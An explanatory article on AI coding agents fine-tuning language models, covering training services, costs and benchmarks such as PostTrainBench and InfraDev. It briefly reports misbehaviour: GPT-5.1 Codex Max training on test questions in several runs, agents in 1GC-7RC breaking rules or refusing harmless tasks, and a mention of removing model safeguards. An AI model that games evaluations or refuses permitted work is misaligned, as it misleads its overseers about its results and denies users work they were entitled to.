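To train a model too large for one GPU, a user could rent a machine with several GPUs and have the agent work out how to split the model across them. A training service removes that work by running the heavy computation on its own GPUs, while the user or agent writes the training loop.

In Tinker, from Thinking Machines, the training loop is a Python script that runs on an ordinary computer. The script calls `forward_backward()` to compute gradients, `optim_step()` to update the weights, `sample()` to generate text and `save_state()` to save progress. The agent still chooses the data, the loss and the settings, but it doesn't have to distribute the model or handle hardware failures. According to Thinking Machines' documentation from October 2025, Tinker offered LoRA but not full fine-tuning, and users could download the trained weights.

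Tinker supports models from 1B to more than a trillion parameters. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Tinker added Kimi K2, which has one trillion parameters, in December 2025. At 16 bits, its weights alone would take 2,000 GB, far more than Hugging Face's largest machine holds. Customers also use Tinker for reinforcement learning on large models. According to Thinking Machines, a company called Mantic used it to train the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-120b to forecast world events, with about 10,000 questions whose answers were already known.

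Tinker charges by the token instead of the hour. Beam (2026), a cloud company, listed its training prices from 17 July 2026 as $0.44 per million tokens for Qwen3-8B and $6.60 for Qwen3.5-397B, which is about 50 times larger. If the bicycle shop's 2,000 emails average 300 tokens and the model goes through them three times, training on those 1.8 million tokens would cost about $0.79 with the small model and $11.88 with the large one.

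Reinforcement learning costs more because the customer also pays for the text the model generates. Generating text with Qwen3-8B costs $0.60 per million tokens. Four million tokens of practice answers would cost $2.40 to generate and another $1.76 to train on, not including the charge for reading the questions.

A larger model can cost less to train than a smaller one. Thinking Machines' *Model Lineup* recommends mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses about three billion at a time, and training it costs $1.18 per million tokens. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B uses all its weights and costs $4.10. Thinking Machines includes its advice to use mixture-of-experts models in a skill for coding agents, along with an instruction to set up evaluation before training.

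Cortex Training, from the data company Snowflake, divides the work in a similar way. It supports both full fine-tuning and LoRA, and Snowflake says that agents can use it to customise models for people without specialist AI knowledge. In Snowflake's benchmarks it cost up to 61% less than competing services, but a vendor's best case is not a reliable guide to what a typical customer will save.

Snowflake's *Own Your Intelligence* describes a fictional distributor that wants a model to make reordering decisions. The user trains Qwen3-8B with LoRA on 200 past decisions and compares the result with the original model on 20 others. The training loop runs in a notebook on a CPU, while Snowflake uses four H200 GPUs for training and four for generating text. The example takes 20 to 30 minutes of GPU time, including a test of the finished model.

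This is a lot of hardware for a small job. Eight H200s would cost $13 to $20 for that long at Hugging Face's prices. The job trains on at most about 250,000 tokens, which would cost around 11 cents on Tinker. A company whose data is already with Snowflake might still choose Cortex Training, but for a single small model it could pay more for the convenience than for the training.

### When the agent has to change the infrastructure

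Large projects may need changes to the training software. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on Qwen3.5-397B, with 12 servers generating answers and eight training the model. Mercor, which sells training data made by experts, had Claude Code spend one night trying different ways to divide the model and its data among the GPUs in order to speed up the training software. It also recommends using coding agents to find bugs by reading records of failed attempts. The model's success rate on office tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%, but people designed the project and most of the experiments.

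*InfraDev* (Deng, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents can make larger changes to this kind of software. It used 36 real changes to three widely used programs: Megatron-LM for training, vLLM for running models and verl for reinforcement learning. The changes averaged 17 files and about 1,800 lines. An agent had two and a half hours to reproduce each change from a description of what it should do.

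To resolve a task, a model had to pass every test that the original developers' code passed. The six models resolved between 25.0% and 38.9% of the tasks, and GPT-6 Sol resolved the most. They resolved 28.6% to 57.1% of the seven reinforcement learning tasks, but each resolved only one of the ten vLLM tasks. Most models still passed 74% to 83% of the tests on an average task.

Passing the project's own tests was not enough to show that a change worked. Deng and colleagues wrote additional tests, and 32% of the submissions that had passed all the official tests failed them. An agent could write a memory-saving feature that gave the right output but saved no memory, and a user renting GPUs by the hour might notice only when the bill was higher than expected.

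InfraDev is harder than ordinary fine-tuning, where the agent uses existing software without rewriting it. Its results are a good reason to choose a training service or a standard library over asking an agent to build a distributed training system. The agents may also fail partly because they lack knowledge. When Deng and colleagues wrote a skill covering the common mistakes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 52.6% of the 19 Megatron-LM tasks, up from 42.1%, a difference of only two tasks.

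### GPU costs and agent costs

For a small job, the agent's own language model can cost more than the GPU. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) recorded both costs in *PostTrainBench*, which tested agents on 28 fine-tuning tasks. Each agent had up to ten hours on one H100 GPU per task. At $2.50 to $3 an hour, the GPU costs at most about $30 per task, or $840 for all 28. The cloud company Runpod charges $2.89 an hour for one version of the H100, which is within that range.

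Model fees varied far more. Rank and colleagues list them "per run", but the amounts evidently cover all 28 tasks, since they also report that a single task with Claude Opus 4.5 cost $4.62. The averages below are the listed fees divided by 28.

| Model and coding agent | Model fees for 28 tasks | Average per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 in Codex | Under $35 | Under $1.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | $85 | $3 |
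| Claude Opus 4.5 in OpenCode | $250 | $9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | $420 | $15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | $600–750 | $21–27 |
| Qwen3 Max in Claude Code | $910 | $33 |

The GPU accounted for nearly all of the cost of using GPT-5.2. Qwen3 Max's model fees could exceed the GPU bill, yet it ranked near the bottom. Opus 4.5 cost much less in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, than in Claude Code.

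These prices go out of date quickly. In InfraDev, GPT-5.6 Sol cost an average of $17.98 per task, while the newer GPT-6 Sol cost $5.37 and solved more tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, cost $1.89 per task and solved as many as GPT-5.6 Sol.

A dollar in fees for the agent's language model would be most of the bill for the 13-cent job in Hugging Face's tutorial. Users with a flat subscription to their coding agent may not see a separate charge, but these fees still count against their allowance. A cheaper model is probably good enough to submit a standard job from a ready-made script. Letting the agent stop while the GPU works also saves money, because the user pays for the language model to read the logs each time it checks them.

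## How well agents fine-tune models on their own

An agent can complete a training run without improving the model. It can also raise the model's score on one test while leaving it no better, or worse, at everything else. Improving a model in general is much harder, because training that helps with maths may hurt writing or coding. People who say an agent "trained a model" can mean any of these, so it helps to check which one they measured.

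Strong agents now complete runs reliably. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 26 of 500 jobs failed when four agents were left to train a model for 104 hours. Weaker agents were less reliable. Rank and colleagues found that many runs by Alibaba's Qwen3 Max stopped after 30 minutes to three hours without producing a working model.

Checking whether the fine-tuned model is better takes more work. Much of the published evidence comes from PostTrainBench, a benchmark Rank and colleagues described in a March 2026 paper.

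### How PostTrainBench works

Each PostTrainBench task pairs one base model with one test, and the agent has to get the model's score on that test as high as it can. There are four base models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B) and seven tests, which makes 28 tasks.

The agent gets the base model, ten hours on one H100 GPU, internet access and a script that scores the model on the test. It gets no starter code, training data, recommended settings or answers to questions. It can use any training method and data from any source, but it may not train on the test's questions, change the scoring script or start from a different model. Another language model checks the agent's code afterwards, and if it finds test data in the training set or a substituted model, the run gets the base model's score.

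The overall score is a weighted average of the seven tests. The weight of test i is

wᵢ = 1 / (Iᵢ − Bᵢ)

where Iᵢ is the average score of the four official instruct models on that test and Bᵢ is the average score of the four base models before any fine-tuning. Dividing each weight by the sum of all seven makes them add up to 1.

Closing the whole gap between the base models and the official models on any one of the seven tests adds about 6.2 points to the overall score. On AIME 2025, a maths competition, the base models scored 1.7% and the official models 29.2%, a gap of 27.5 points. The gap on function calling was 83.5 points, so one extra point on AIME adds about three times as much to the overall score as one on function calling. The base models scored 7.5% overall and the official models 51.1%, so an agent that scores 29.3% has closed half the gap on average.

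Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the result as a measure of "broad post-training competence". "Broad" applies to the agent, which trains a separate model for each task, so none of the 28 models has to do well on more than one test.

### One run from start to finish

Rank and colleagues published a condensed log of one run, in which Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. The agent wrote a list of seven tasks, checked how much time it had, and tested the base model on 20 problems, none of which the model solved.

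The agent then searched the web for a programming dataset and wrote a script for SFT with LoRA. To keep HumanEval's problems out of the training data, the script listed more than 70 function names from the test and removed any example that defined a function with one of those names.

The agent set up its first training run to go through 203,178 examples twice. The run was 38% complete when the command timed out after 5 hours and 43 minutes. A trial of a few minutes would have shown that the full run needed almost 15 hours.

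With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, doubled the batch size and went through the data once. This run finished, but the model failed to load for testing because a configuration file was missing. The agent identified the file and downloaded it from the original model's page. The model then solved 28.7% of 150 problems.

A final run of two passes through 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%. The whole attempt took 104 turns of the agent's loop, 9 hours and 20 minutes, and $4.62 in model fees.

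The agent recovered from two failures without help but spent more than half its time on a run that produced nothing. The result is a real improvement over zero, but the official instruct models in PostTrainBench averaged 71.5% on the same test.

### The first results

The best agent in March 2026 was Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, with an overall score of 23.2%. The table compares the models it fine-tuned with the base models, the official instruct models, and the base models given a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training. All figures are percentages, averaged over the four base models.

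| Test | Base models | Base models shown examples | Opus 4.6's models | Official instruct models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
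| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Opus 4.6 closed about 36% of the gap between the base models and the official ones. Putting examples in the prompt closed about 24%.

The difference between those two figures comes entirely from function calling, in which a model has to write a request to another program with the right function name and exact values. The models Opus 4.6 trained scored 74 points higher on this test than the base models shown examples, which adds about 5.5 points to the weighted average. Their overall lead was only 5.1 points, so on the other six tests taken together, ten hours of training by the best available agent did no better than showing the base models examples in the prompt.

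The scores also varied a lot between attempts. Rank and colleagues ran the leading agents three times on each task, and Opus 4.6's function-calling average had a standard deviation of 17.8 points. They ran many of the other agents only once per task, so small differences in ranking don't mean much.

However, agents improved quickly between model generations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.5, from November 2025, scored 17.1%. In the later conference version of the paper, Rank and colleagues reported that the best agent scored 27.9%, while the official models still scored 51.1%.

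### Where agents beat the official models

In three cases, an agent's model scored higher than the official instruct model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, against 67% for Google's version. An agent trained SmolLM3-3B to 91% on the same test, against 84% for Hugging Face's version. On GPQA, an agent's version of Gemma scored 33% and Google's scored 31%.

The function-calling results are impressive for ten hours on one GPU, since official post-training can take thousands of GPU-hours. But Google's developers needed a model that could also chat, write, reason and refuse dangerous requests, whereas the agent had to do well on only one test. The 89% was also unusually high for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which averaged 30.8% on function calling and trained on the test's questions in several other runs. The two-point GPQA win is too small to mean much, because it amounts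 to about nine of the test's 448 questions.

Companies that develop fine-tuning agents have reported similar gains. Hugging Face reported that ml-intern raised a model's GPQA score from 10% to 32%. Fastino reported a rise from 15.86% to 59.23% on FinQA, a set of questions about companies' financial reports. Both companies were reporting on their own products, and each result comes from a single test. GPQA questions are multiple choice with four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. A model that scores 10% must often be failing to give a valid answer, and most of the rise to 32% could come from fixing that.

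A business with one narrow task may only need a model that does well on one test, as long as that test measures the task. The bicycle shop has no benchmark for replying to customers, so the owner would have to write one before the agent had a reliable score to improve.

### Answer format and distillation

Rank and colleagues expected the climb from 7.5% to about 30% to be relatively easy. A base model often scores below its ability because it gives answers in a form that the scoring program doesn't accept. A short round of SFT can teach it the right form. PostTrainBench keeps the prompt for each test fixed, so an agent has to solve this problem by training the model rather than by rewriting the prompt.

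Outside the benchmark, users can change the prompt, so it makes sense to try the base model with a few good examples, or the official instruct model, before paying for a training run. If that works almost as well as fine-tuning, the training would mostly have taught the model a format.

Going much beyond 30% probably requires an additional method, and Rank and colleagues suggest distillation as one option. Distillation can raise a small model's score quickly because the small model learns from a stronger model's solutions. It reportedly explains much of Claude Opus 4.8's later improvement on PostTrainBench.

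An agent can write training data itself instead of calling another model. While training Gemma for HealthBench, Opus 4.5 wrote some of the examples, including questions such as "I've been having headaches for the past few days" and suitable answers. The small model was thus learning from the much larger model running the experiment.

Distillation is a good way to build a useful small model, as in the prompt-rewriting project that used ml-intern. Its role in these scores matters more to people who read them as a sign that AI systems could soon improve themselves, because transferring some of a strong model's ability to a weak one doesn't show that the strong model can produce a model stronger than itself.

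### Newer agents and newer versions

In version 1.2 of PostTrainBench, from September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 43.8% and GPT-6 Astra scores 41.9%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the original 23.2% or the official models' 51.1%, so they don't show how much agents have improved or that agents are now only seven points behind the official models.

Rank and colleagues planned from the start to replace tests that had become too easy and to add newer base models. If the new base models start with higher scores, an agent can do the same work as before and finish with a higher score. New tests or base models also change the gaps that determine the weights. Agents and official instruct models can therefore be compared fairly only on the same version of the benchmark.

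*TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for a single base model, Qwen3-4B, using the seven original tests and the original weights. The base model scored 4.5% and the official instruct model 44.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in Codex, reached 36.5%, which closes about 79% of the gap. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code reached 30.8%.

The two agents were good at different things. GPT-5.6 Sol's models beat the official model on function calling, 93.5% to 84.0%, and came within three points of it on GPQA and HealthBench. In creative writing they scored only 13.6%, against 49.2% for the official model. Opus 4.8's models did much better at creative writing, scoring 37.2%, and beat the official model on HealthBench. But they solved only 29.0% of the HumanEval problems, while the official model solved 70.1%.

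Worked examples in the prompt are still hard to beat. In the original PostTrainBench measurements, Qwen3-4B's base model scored 31.7% with them and no training. The two papers' set-ups may differ slightly, so the one-point difference from Opus 4.8 isn't meaningful by itself, but even GPT-5.6 Sol's lead is modest, at about five points.

These scores also depend on the program around the language model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's Codex but only 7.7% in OpenCode, barely more than the base models. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that have improved PostTrainBench results by giving the agent's work more structure. One keeps a tree of the datasets it has tried and a record of what it learned from them. Another has separate workflows for planning, preparing data, training and testing.

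### Can agents do reinforcement learning?

The agents in the first PostTrainBench results relied almost entirely on SFT. Only Claude models used GRPO, always after a first round of SFT. Sonnet 4.6 tried it on a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 on 3%. Rank and colleagues found only one use of DPO across all agents and runs.

This could mean that the agents couldn't do reinforcement learning, or that SFT was good enough for these tests. *Agent^2 RL-Bench* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) uses six tasks to test which is true. The easiest use fixed problems and score the answers with rules. In the hardest, the model has to act in an environment and learn from its own attempts, so the agent must build software that runs the model, records what it does and turns the results into rewards.

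The biggest success was on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which a model completes chores by typing commands. One agent trained the model with SFT, then with GRPO on the model's own new attempts, and raised its success rate from 5.97% to 93.28%. On DeepSearchQA, which tests research over many web searches, the improvement was 2.75 points, small enough to be noise.

The choice of language model mattered a great deal. With the same agent program, switching models changed the gain on interactive tasks from almost nothing to 78 points.

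Chen and colleagues found that SFT usually produced the best final model within the fixed budgets. Reinforcement learning with fresh attempts did so only on ALFWorld. The improvement there is far too large to be luck, so at least some agents can build a complete reinforcement learning system, but one success in six tasks is weak evidence that they can do so whenever a project needs it.

### Improving several abilities at once

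PostTrainBench has two weaknesses as a guide to whether agents can make generally better models. It rewards training a separate, specialized model for each test, and it lets the agent repeatedly check its score on the same test that determines the final result. An agent can therefore fit its training data closely to that test, even if it never copies a question.

*PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addressed both problems. Its agents had to improve one model in maths, code, finance, medicine and science. Over five rounds, an agent chose training data from the Hub, fine-tuned the model, saw its results on a practice test in each field and decided what to change. Separate hidden tests determined the final result.

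Wang and colleagues tried three agents on three base models of three to seven billion parameters. The agents could use only SFT with LoRA, on at most 40,000 examples and 15 million tokens per round.

The gains were small. At the round with the highest practice scores, Claude Code with Opus 5 had raised the hidden scores by an average of 2.3 points. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.6 points, and CheetahClaw, an open-source agent program, lost 0.3 points with a DeepSeek model.

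Most of Opus 5's gain came from one base model, Ministral 3 3B, whose score in medicine rose from 23.7% to 38.5%. Wang and colleagues note that before fine-tuning this model often hadn't ended its answers with an option letter, so part of the rise again came from correct formatting. With Qwen3-4B, Opus 5 gained 6.9 points in code and 4.3 in medicine but lost 4.4 in maths. PostTrainBench would have shown the gains but not the loss.

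The agents also had trouble judging when to stop. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and base model, practice scores peaked before the last round. An agent that delivers its latest checkpoint will therefore often deliver a worse model than one it already has. Keeping and testing every checkpoint avoids this.

In 43 of 45 cases, a round other than the best overall would have given a higher hidden score in a particular field, by 2.0 points on average. A user who cares mainly about medicine should tell the agent so, because the model with the best average probably won't be the best for medicine.

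These results may underestimate what agents can do, since the rules prohibited reinforcement learning and full fine-tuning. They may also slightly overstate how far the improvements carry over, because in four of the five fields the hidden questions came from the same collection as the practice questions. Only the code test used a different collection.

### A team that matched an official instruct model

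Zhou and colleagues gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 eight GPUs each and had them work as a team for 104 hours to improve Qwen3-4B-Base. The jobs used 3,086 GPU-hours in total, about 300 times what PostTrainBench allows for one task, and the project cost about $11,800.

The team had to produce one model that was good at mathematics, logic, code, general knowledge, following instructions and multi-step tasks. The agents could see their scores on six development tests. They didn't know about six hidden tests of the same abilities, which used questions from other sources, later dates or different types of task. The table shows the average scores in the final measurement.

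| Model | Development tests | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| The agents' model | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 66.5 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, which can reason before answering | 73.3 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 80.5 | 63.0 |

The agents' model performed about as well as Alibaba's official instruct model, with differences within the margin of error. A single model improved on six abilities, and the improvement carried over to tests the agents had never seen, which is the strongest evidence so far that agents can produce a generally better model. It still performed well below Alibaba's best reasoning model, although both write out their reasoning before answering.

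The two models' averages are equal, but some of their individual scores differ widely. In an earlier measurement with a shorter limit on answers, the agents' model scored 78.8% on the hidden test of multi-step tasks, against 65.9% for the official instruct model, but 63.7% in logic, against 81.0%. Without the multi-step tasks, it was 4.2 points behind on the hidden tests.

Those multi-step tasks came from ALFWorld, and people had given the agents starter code that included a way to train on expert demonstrations from ALFWorld, as well as programs for SFT, GRPO and combining models. Without any changes, this code raised the base model's score from zero to 34.9% on the hidden multi-step tasks and from 8.7% to 20.4% on the hidden tests overall, but the agents still had to find most of the improvement themselves.

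They did so with known methods, in four stages:

1. Each agent fine-tuned the base model with SFT on its own mixture of about 300,000 to 600,000 examples.
2. The agents used GRPO with rewards that a program could check.
3. They averaged the weights of models that different agents had trained.
4. They had the combined model answer each training problem four times, kept the shortest correct answer and trained on those answers.

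The second stage includes the best example of an agent doing research. After SFT, one agent's model scored 49.7% on the development tests. The agent read the answers that had hit the length limit and found that many were stuck repeating themselves. This happened when the model always chose the most probable next token, as it did in most of the tests. GRPO normally trains on answers sampled with some randomness, which rarely got stuck, so the training had few repetitive answers to correct.

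The agent changed the software so that a quarter of the practice answers were generated by always choosing the most probable token. Answers that got stuck earned no reward, so the model learned to avoid getting stuck. On a small set of check questions, stuck answers fell from 86 to 18. The development score rose to 57.3%, helped by new training problems. The other three agents copied the change within hours.

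The agents were less careful about their data. Within the first hour, all four chose the same public dataset as their main source, and none ran a controlled comparison with another dataset. They checked the format, length and difficulty of the examples but rarely whether the answers were right. One agent noticed that some of the supposedly correct answers looked like noise and planned a filter to remove them, but never ran it.

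That dataset consists of reasoning written by a stronger model. Zhou and colleagues didn't let the agents call or download a teacher model, but the agents still benefited from distillation other people had already done, so they didn't reach this level from the base model alone. The comparison with the official model isn't unfair, though, because Alibaba also used distillation from its larger models to build its small Qwen3 models.

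People also influenced the project, so the agents weren't working entirely on their own. Zhou and colleagues gave no research advice, but they had improved the agents' tools after watching earlier attempts. Almost 16 hours into the run, they told the agents that the result would depend on the team's best model, a rule they had left out of the instructions. Until then, the agents had read each other's files but hadn't used each other's models. The first agent to use a teammate's model fetched the checkpoint 56 seconds after the message arrived, and from hour 21 every new best model combined the work of several agents.

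The evidence so far comes from one project with one small base model. The four agents submitted models of about the same quality, but they had shared their work, so the similar results don't show that a second attempt would go as well. The gains also slowed sharply. The team reached about 60% on the development tests within the first day, for $2,400, and the last six points cost about $8,000.

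## Which skills a person still needs, and who can now train a model

The four agents that matched Alibaba's instruct model had help from researchers, who built their tools, wrote the tests and clarified the instructions partway through. Most people who might want a fine-tuned model have no such help. The argument that they can now train one anyway has four premises:

1. Practical know-how was the main barrier.
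2. Agents supply that know-how.
3. The hardware and the data are within reach.
4. The user can tell whether the finished model is good.

The argument works best for programmers who have never trained a model. It works fairly well for people who know their own field and have data from it, and for small firms that employ such people. Academics who study language models gain speed more than access. Complete novices gain the least, because an agent will train a model for them but they may not be able to judge it. (The argument applies equally to people who want to remove a model's safeguards.)

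### Was know-how the main barrier?

In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) classified 662 discussion threads about 38 popular models on the Hub. The most common topics were access and licensing (137 threads) and getting a model to run (121), followed by documentation (72), fine-tuning (67), hardware needs (47) and conflicts between software libraries (30).

An agent can help with most of these problems by reading the documentation, sorting out the libraries and writing the code that loads the model. Together with fine-tuning, those problems account for 290 mentions (one thread can raise several), about twice as many as access and licensing. A lack of practical know-how was therefore probably the largest barrier for these users, but most of what they lacked was unrelated to fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues also found that people had trouble fine-tuning even with LoRA, which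 is meant to make it easy.

An agent can't fix a licensing problem. Many of these complaints concerned Meta's Llama models, which people can download from the Hub only after accepting Meta's terms and getting approval. The user can often avoid the wait by choosing a model with fewer conditions.

The threads come from people who had already found a model and tried to use it, so they leave out anyone who gave up earlier or never thought of fine-tuning. OpenAI's hosted service gives a rough idea of how many others might want to train a model, because it required so little of its customers. It attracted thousands of organizations but not millions, probably because a good prompt is enough for most purposes. Many people who don't fine-tune models don't need to, and agents won't change that.

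### Execution and strategy

Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* which kind of know-how agents have. They divided the choices in a training run into strategy and execution. Strategy covers the training algorithm, the data source and the training stages, such as SFT alone or SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Execution covers the rest, including data formats, learning rates and bug fixes. The bicycle shop's agent would be changing its strategy if it moved from SFT to DPO, but only its execution if it lowered the learning rate.

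Let V(s, x) be the test score that strategy s gets with execution choices x. V\*(s) is the best score possible with that strategy, and V\* is the best score possible with any strategy. If a run τ never leaves its first strategy, s₁, and its best score is V(τ), then

V\* − V(τ) = [V\* − V\*(s₁)] + [V\*(s₁) − V(τ)]

The first bracket is the strategy gap and the second is the execution gap. Suppose the best possible approach to a task would score 80, the best possible SFT would score 65, and the agent's SFT scores 60. The agent is 20 points short. The strategy gap is 15 points, because the agent chose SFT, and the execution gap is 5, because it could have done SFT better. Tuning the SFT settings can therefore gain at most 5 points.

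Nobody knows V\* for a real task, so a user can't calculate the two gaps. But the equation helps in thinking about a run that has stopped improving, because more of the same work can close only the execution gap.

### How often agents change strategy

Lim and colleagues looked for strategy changes in 1,338 runs from PostTrainBench, where an agent has ten hours to raise a small model's score on one test. The runs covered 20 combinations of agent program and language model.

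Of the 1,338 runs, 438 (about a third) never started training, meaning that no command began to update a model's weights. Lim and colleagues call agents "reliable executors", which fits the runs that started training much better than the whole set. Weaker models may explain many of the failures, since Rank and colleagues saw many of Qwen3 Max's runs end early. A user with a strong, recent agent should expect far fewer failures.

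Agents started training 5,111 times across the 900 runs. They changed strategy in only 74 (2.1%) of the 3,557 pairs of successive attempts that Lim and colleagues could compare. They changed the data source in 38 pairs, the algorithm in 35 and the training stages in one.

The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because Lim and colleagues could identify where the data came from in fewer than half of the attempts. A low rate is not always a fault. Claude Code never changed strategy on the function-calling test, but it had little reason to, because its models averaged 86%. Its record on AIME 2025, the maths competition, is more worrying, because it kept the same strategy in nearly nine out of ten pairs even though its models solved about 5% of the problems.

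The first strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Where Lim and colleagues could identify it, Claude Code started with full SFT 72% of the time, while Codex started with LoRA or a similar method 90% of the time. Each agent favored the same approach on all seven tests and all four base models. Someone who picks Codex over Claude Code is therefore usually also picking LoRA over full fine-tuning, probably without knowing it.

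That difference may not matter much, since LoRA seems to work about as well as full fine-tuning on small datasets. More importantly, both agents nearly always start with SFT and stay with it, so a user who wants another method should name it in the request.

### What changes an agent's mind

Agents might stick to one strategy because they lack experience. To test this, Lim and colleagues gave Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, three kinds of help:

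- an experiment journal, in which the agent recorded its plans, results and lessons
- a skill library, condensed from 908 documents about training software
- a second agent, the evaluator, which examined checkpoints on request and suggested what to do next

Lim and colleagues gave the agent ten hours on four GPUs to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base for school maths, programming or competition maths, and ran each set-up three times. The agent closed 48.6% of the gap between the base model and the official instruct model without help, and 75.1% with all three kinds of help. Removing the evaluator lowered that figure the most, to 56.8%.

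The agent still kept to its strategy. Lim and colleagues examined one run per test and found that the agent had followed all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions about execution and none of its 21 about strategy, though the evaluator often repeated its strategy suggestions. In the programming run, it recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of its 14 reviews and wrote in the journal that the agent should abandon further SFT. The agent wrote scripts for GRPO but never launched them, and instead trained 14 versions of the model with SFT.

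In Lim and colleagues' experiment, the share of the gap closed rose by more than 26 percentage points while the strategy stayed the same, so the agent's execution must have had a lot of room to improve. They conclude that strategy is the main limit and that agents have little left to gain from better execution, but this result counts against the second claim. A skill and a second agent to check the work could therefore help a great deal with an ordinary SFT job.

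Spending more on the agent's language model had limited value. On school maths, the agent made about 90% of its progress with the first half of its tokens. On competition maths, about 14 million extra tokens produced one more correct answer, which could easily be luck.

Human advice did change the strategy. Before one set of competition maths runs, a reviewer told the agent to spend most of its time on reinforcement learning. The agent did this competently and worked out that it could skip a warm-up stage the reviewer had allowed. But it stuck to the new strategy just as firmly. It got its best scores early and spent the rest of the time adjusting settings without beating them.

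Lim and colleagues also went back to a checkpoint from the middle of a finished run and told the agent which new strategy to try. In a separate attempt from the same checkpoint, they only asked it to reconsider its strategy. All three versions in the table had the same amount of time left.

| Test | Agent continues on its own | Agent reconsiders | Person names a new strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 47.8% | 48.0% | 65.2% |
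| HumanEval (programming) | 52.0% | 31.7% | 62.8% |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

Lim and colleagues raised the school maths score by 17.44 points with one instruction, which told the agent to switch from SFT to GRPO. When they only asked the agent to reconsider its strategy, it concluded every time that its current one was right.

There are good reasons not to expect a single instruction to add 17 points. Lim and colleagues tried this on one run per test, and chose when to intervene and which new strategy to give after seeing how the run had ended. Both runs were also weak before the instruction. Three other runs with the same journal, skills and evaluator, but no human advice, averaged 77.3% on school maths and 62.8% on programming. The instruction brought one poor run up to the usual level and left the other well below it, so starting again might have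 worked as well or better.

Newer agents may also be more flexible. The Opus 5.5 agents in Zhou and colleagues' project moved from SFT to GRPO and then combined their models. However, their starter code included programs for all three steps, which probably made it easier to see what to try next.

### The skill that remains

In ordinary programming, people already leave execution to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people usually decide what to do while Claude decides how to do it. People with more expertise in the subject got more work out of each instruction.

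The shop owner decides what the model should do, and the agent sets the learning rate. The choice of training method falls between these two decisions, and both the owner and the agent may give little thought to whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the right one. If the owner doesn't raise the question, the agent will probably use its default.

Raising it takes some knowledge, though much less than writing the training code. The person who rescued the school maths run needed to know that a program can check answers to maths problems, that GRPO can learn from those checks, and that several rounds of SFT had stopped helping. A programmer, a doctor or a shop owner could learn this in a day, but the doctor and the shop owner would first have to know that there was something to learn.

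It may be easier to have the agent act on a reviewer's advice. In the programming run, the evaluator had already recommended the right kind of change 11 times, but the agent ignored it. A user who read the journal could have told the agent to follow that advice without understanding reinforcement learning. A sensible rule would be to ask a second agent for a review after two or three attempts in a row without improvement, and to spend a fixed share of the remaining time on the reviewer's main suggestion. Nobody seems to have tested how well this works for beginners.

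### Tools built for training

Some of an agent's mistakes come more from its tools than from its judgement. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that even strong agents made basic errors when they had only a command line. They formatted conversations in a way the model didn't expect, or made mistakes when packing several examples into one long sequence.

Yu and colleagues gave agents procedures and scripts for preparing data, training, evaluating, and keeping a log. Some of these limit the agent's choices. For example, it must use one particular training program and do a small trial before a full SFT run. After each evaluation, it must read 15 random answers and decide whether the main failures come from the data, the training, or the way the model runs.

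With these tools, GPT-5.4 in Codex scored 26.9% on PostTrainBench, up from 23.2%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheaper model, rose from 12.1% to 19.6% in OpenCode. The tools helped the weaker model more, perhaps because they replace knowledge that the stronger one already has. Yu and colleagues also tried smaller models as agents, including one with 35 billion parameters, but they did poorly. Even the best result was only about half the official instruct models' score.

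The evaluation tools prevented the most errors. Without them, 22.8% of the agent's attempts to test a model failed, compared with 7.6% when it had the full set. Removing only the training tools lowered the score on one base model from 32.6% to 20.2%, below the 26.7% the agent got with no special tools. PostTrainBench scores vary a lot between attempts, so these differences may partly be due to chance, but a user should probably start with a complete set of tools from one source before trying to assemble their own.

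The choice of agent also matters. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) ran seven coding agents 245 times on tasks that mostly involved training small models from scratch, and found large differences in scores and reliability. Some agents broke the rules, and some refused harmless tasks. A beginner can't easily know about these differences in advance, and the agent is a poor source of advice about whether to use a different one.

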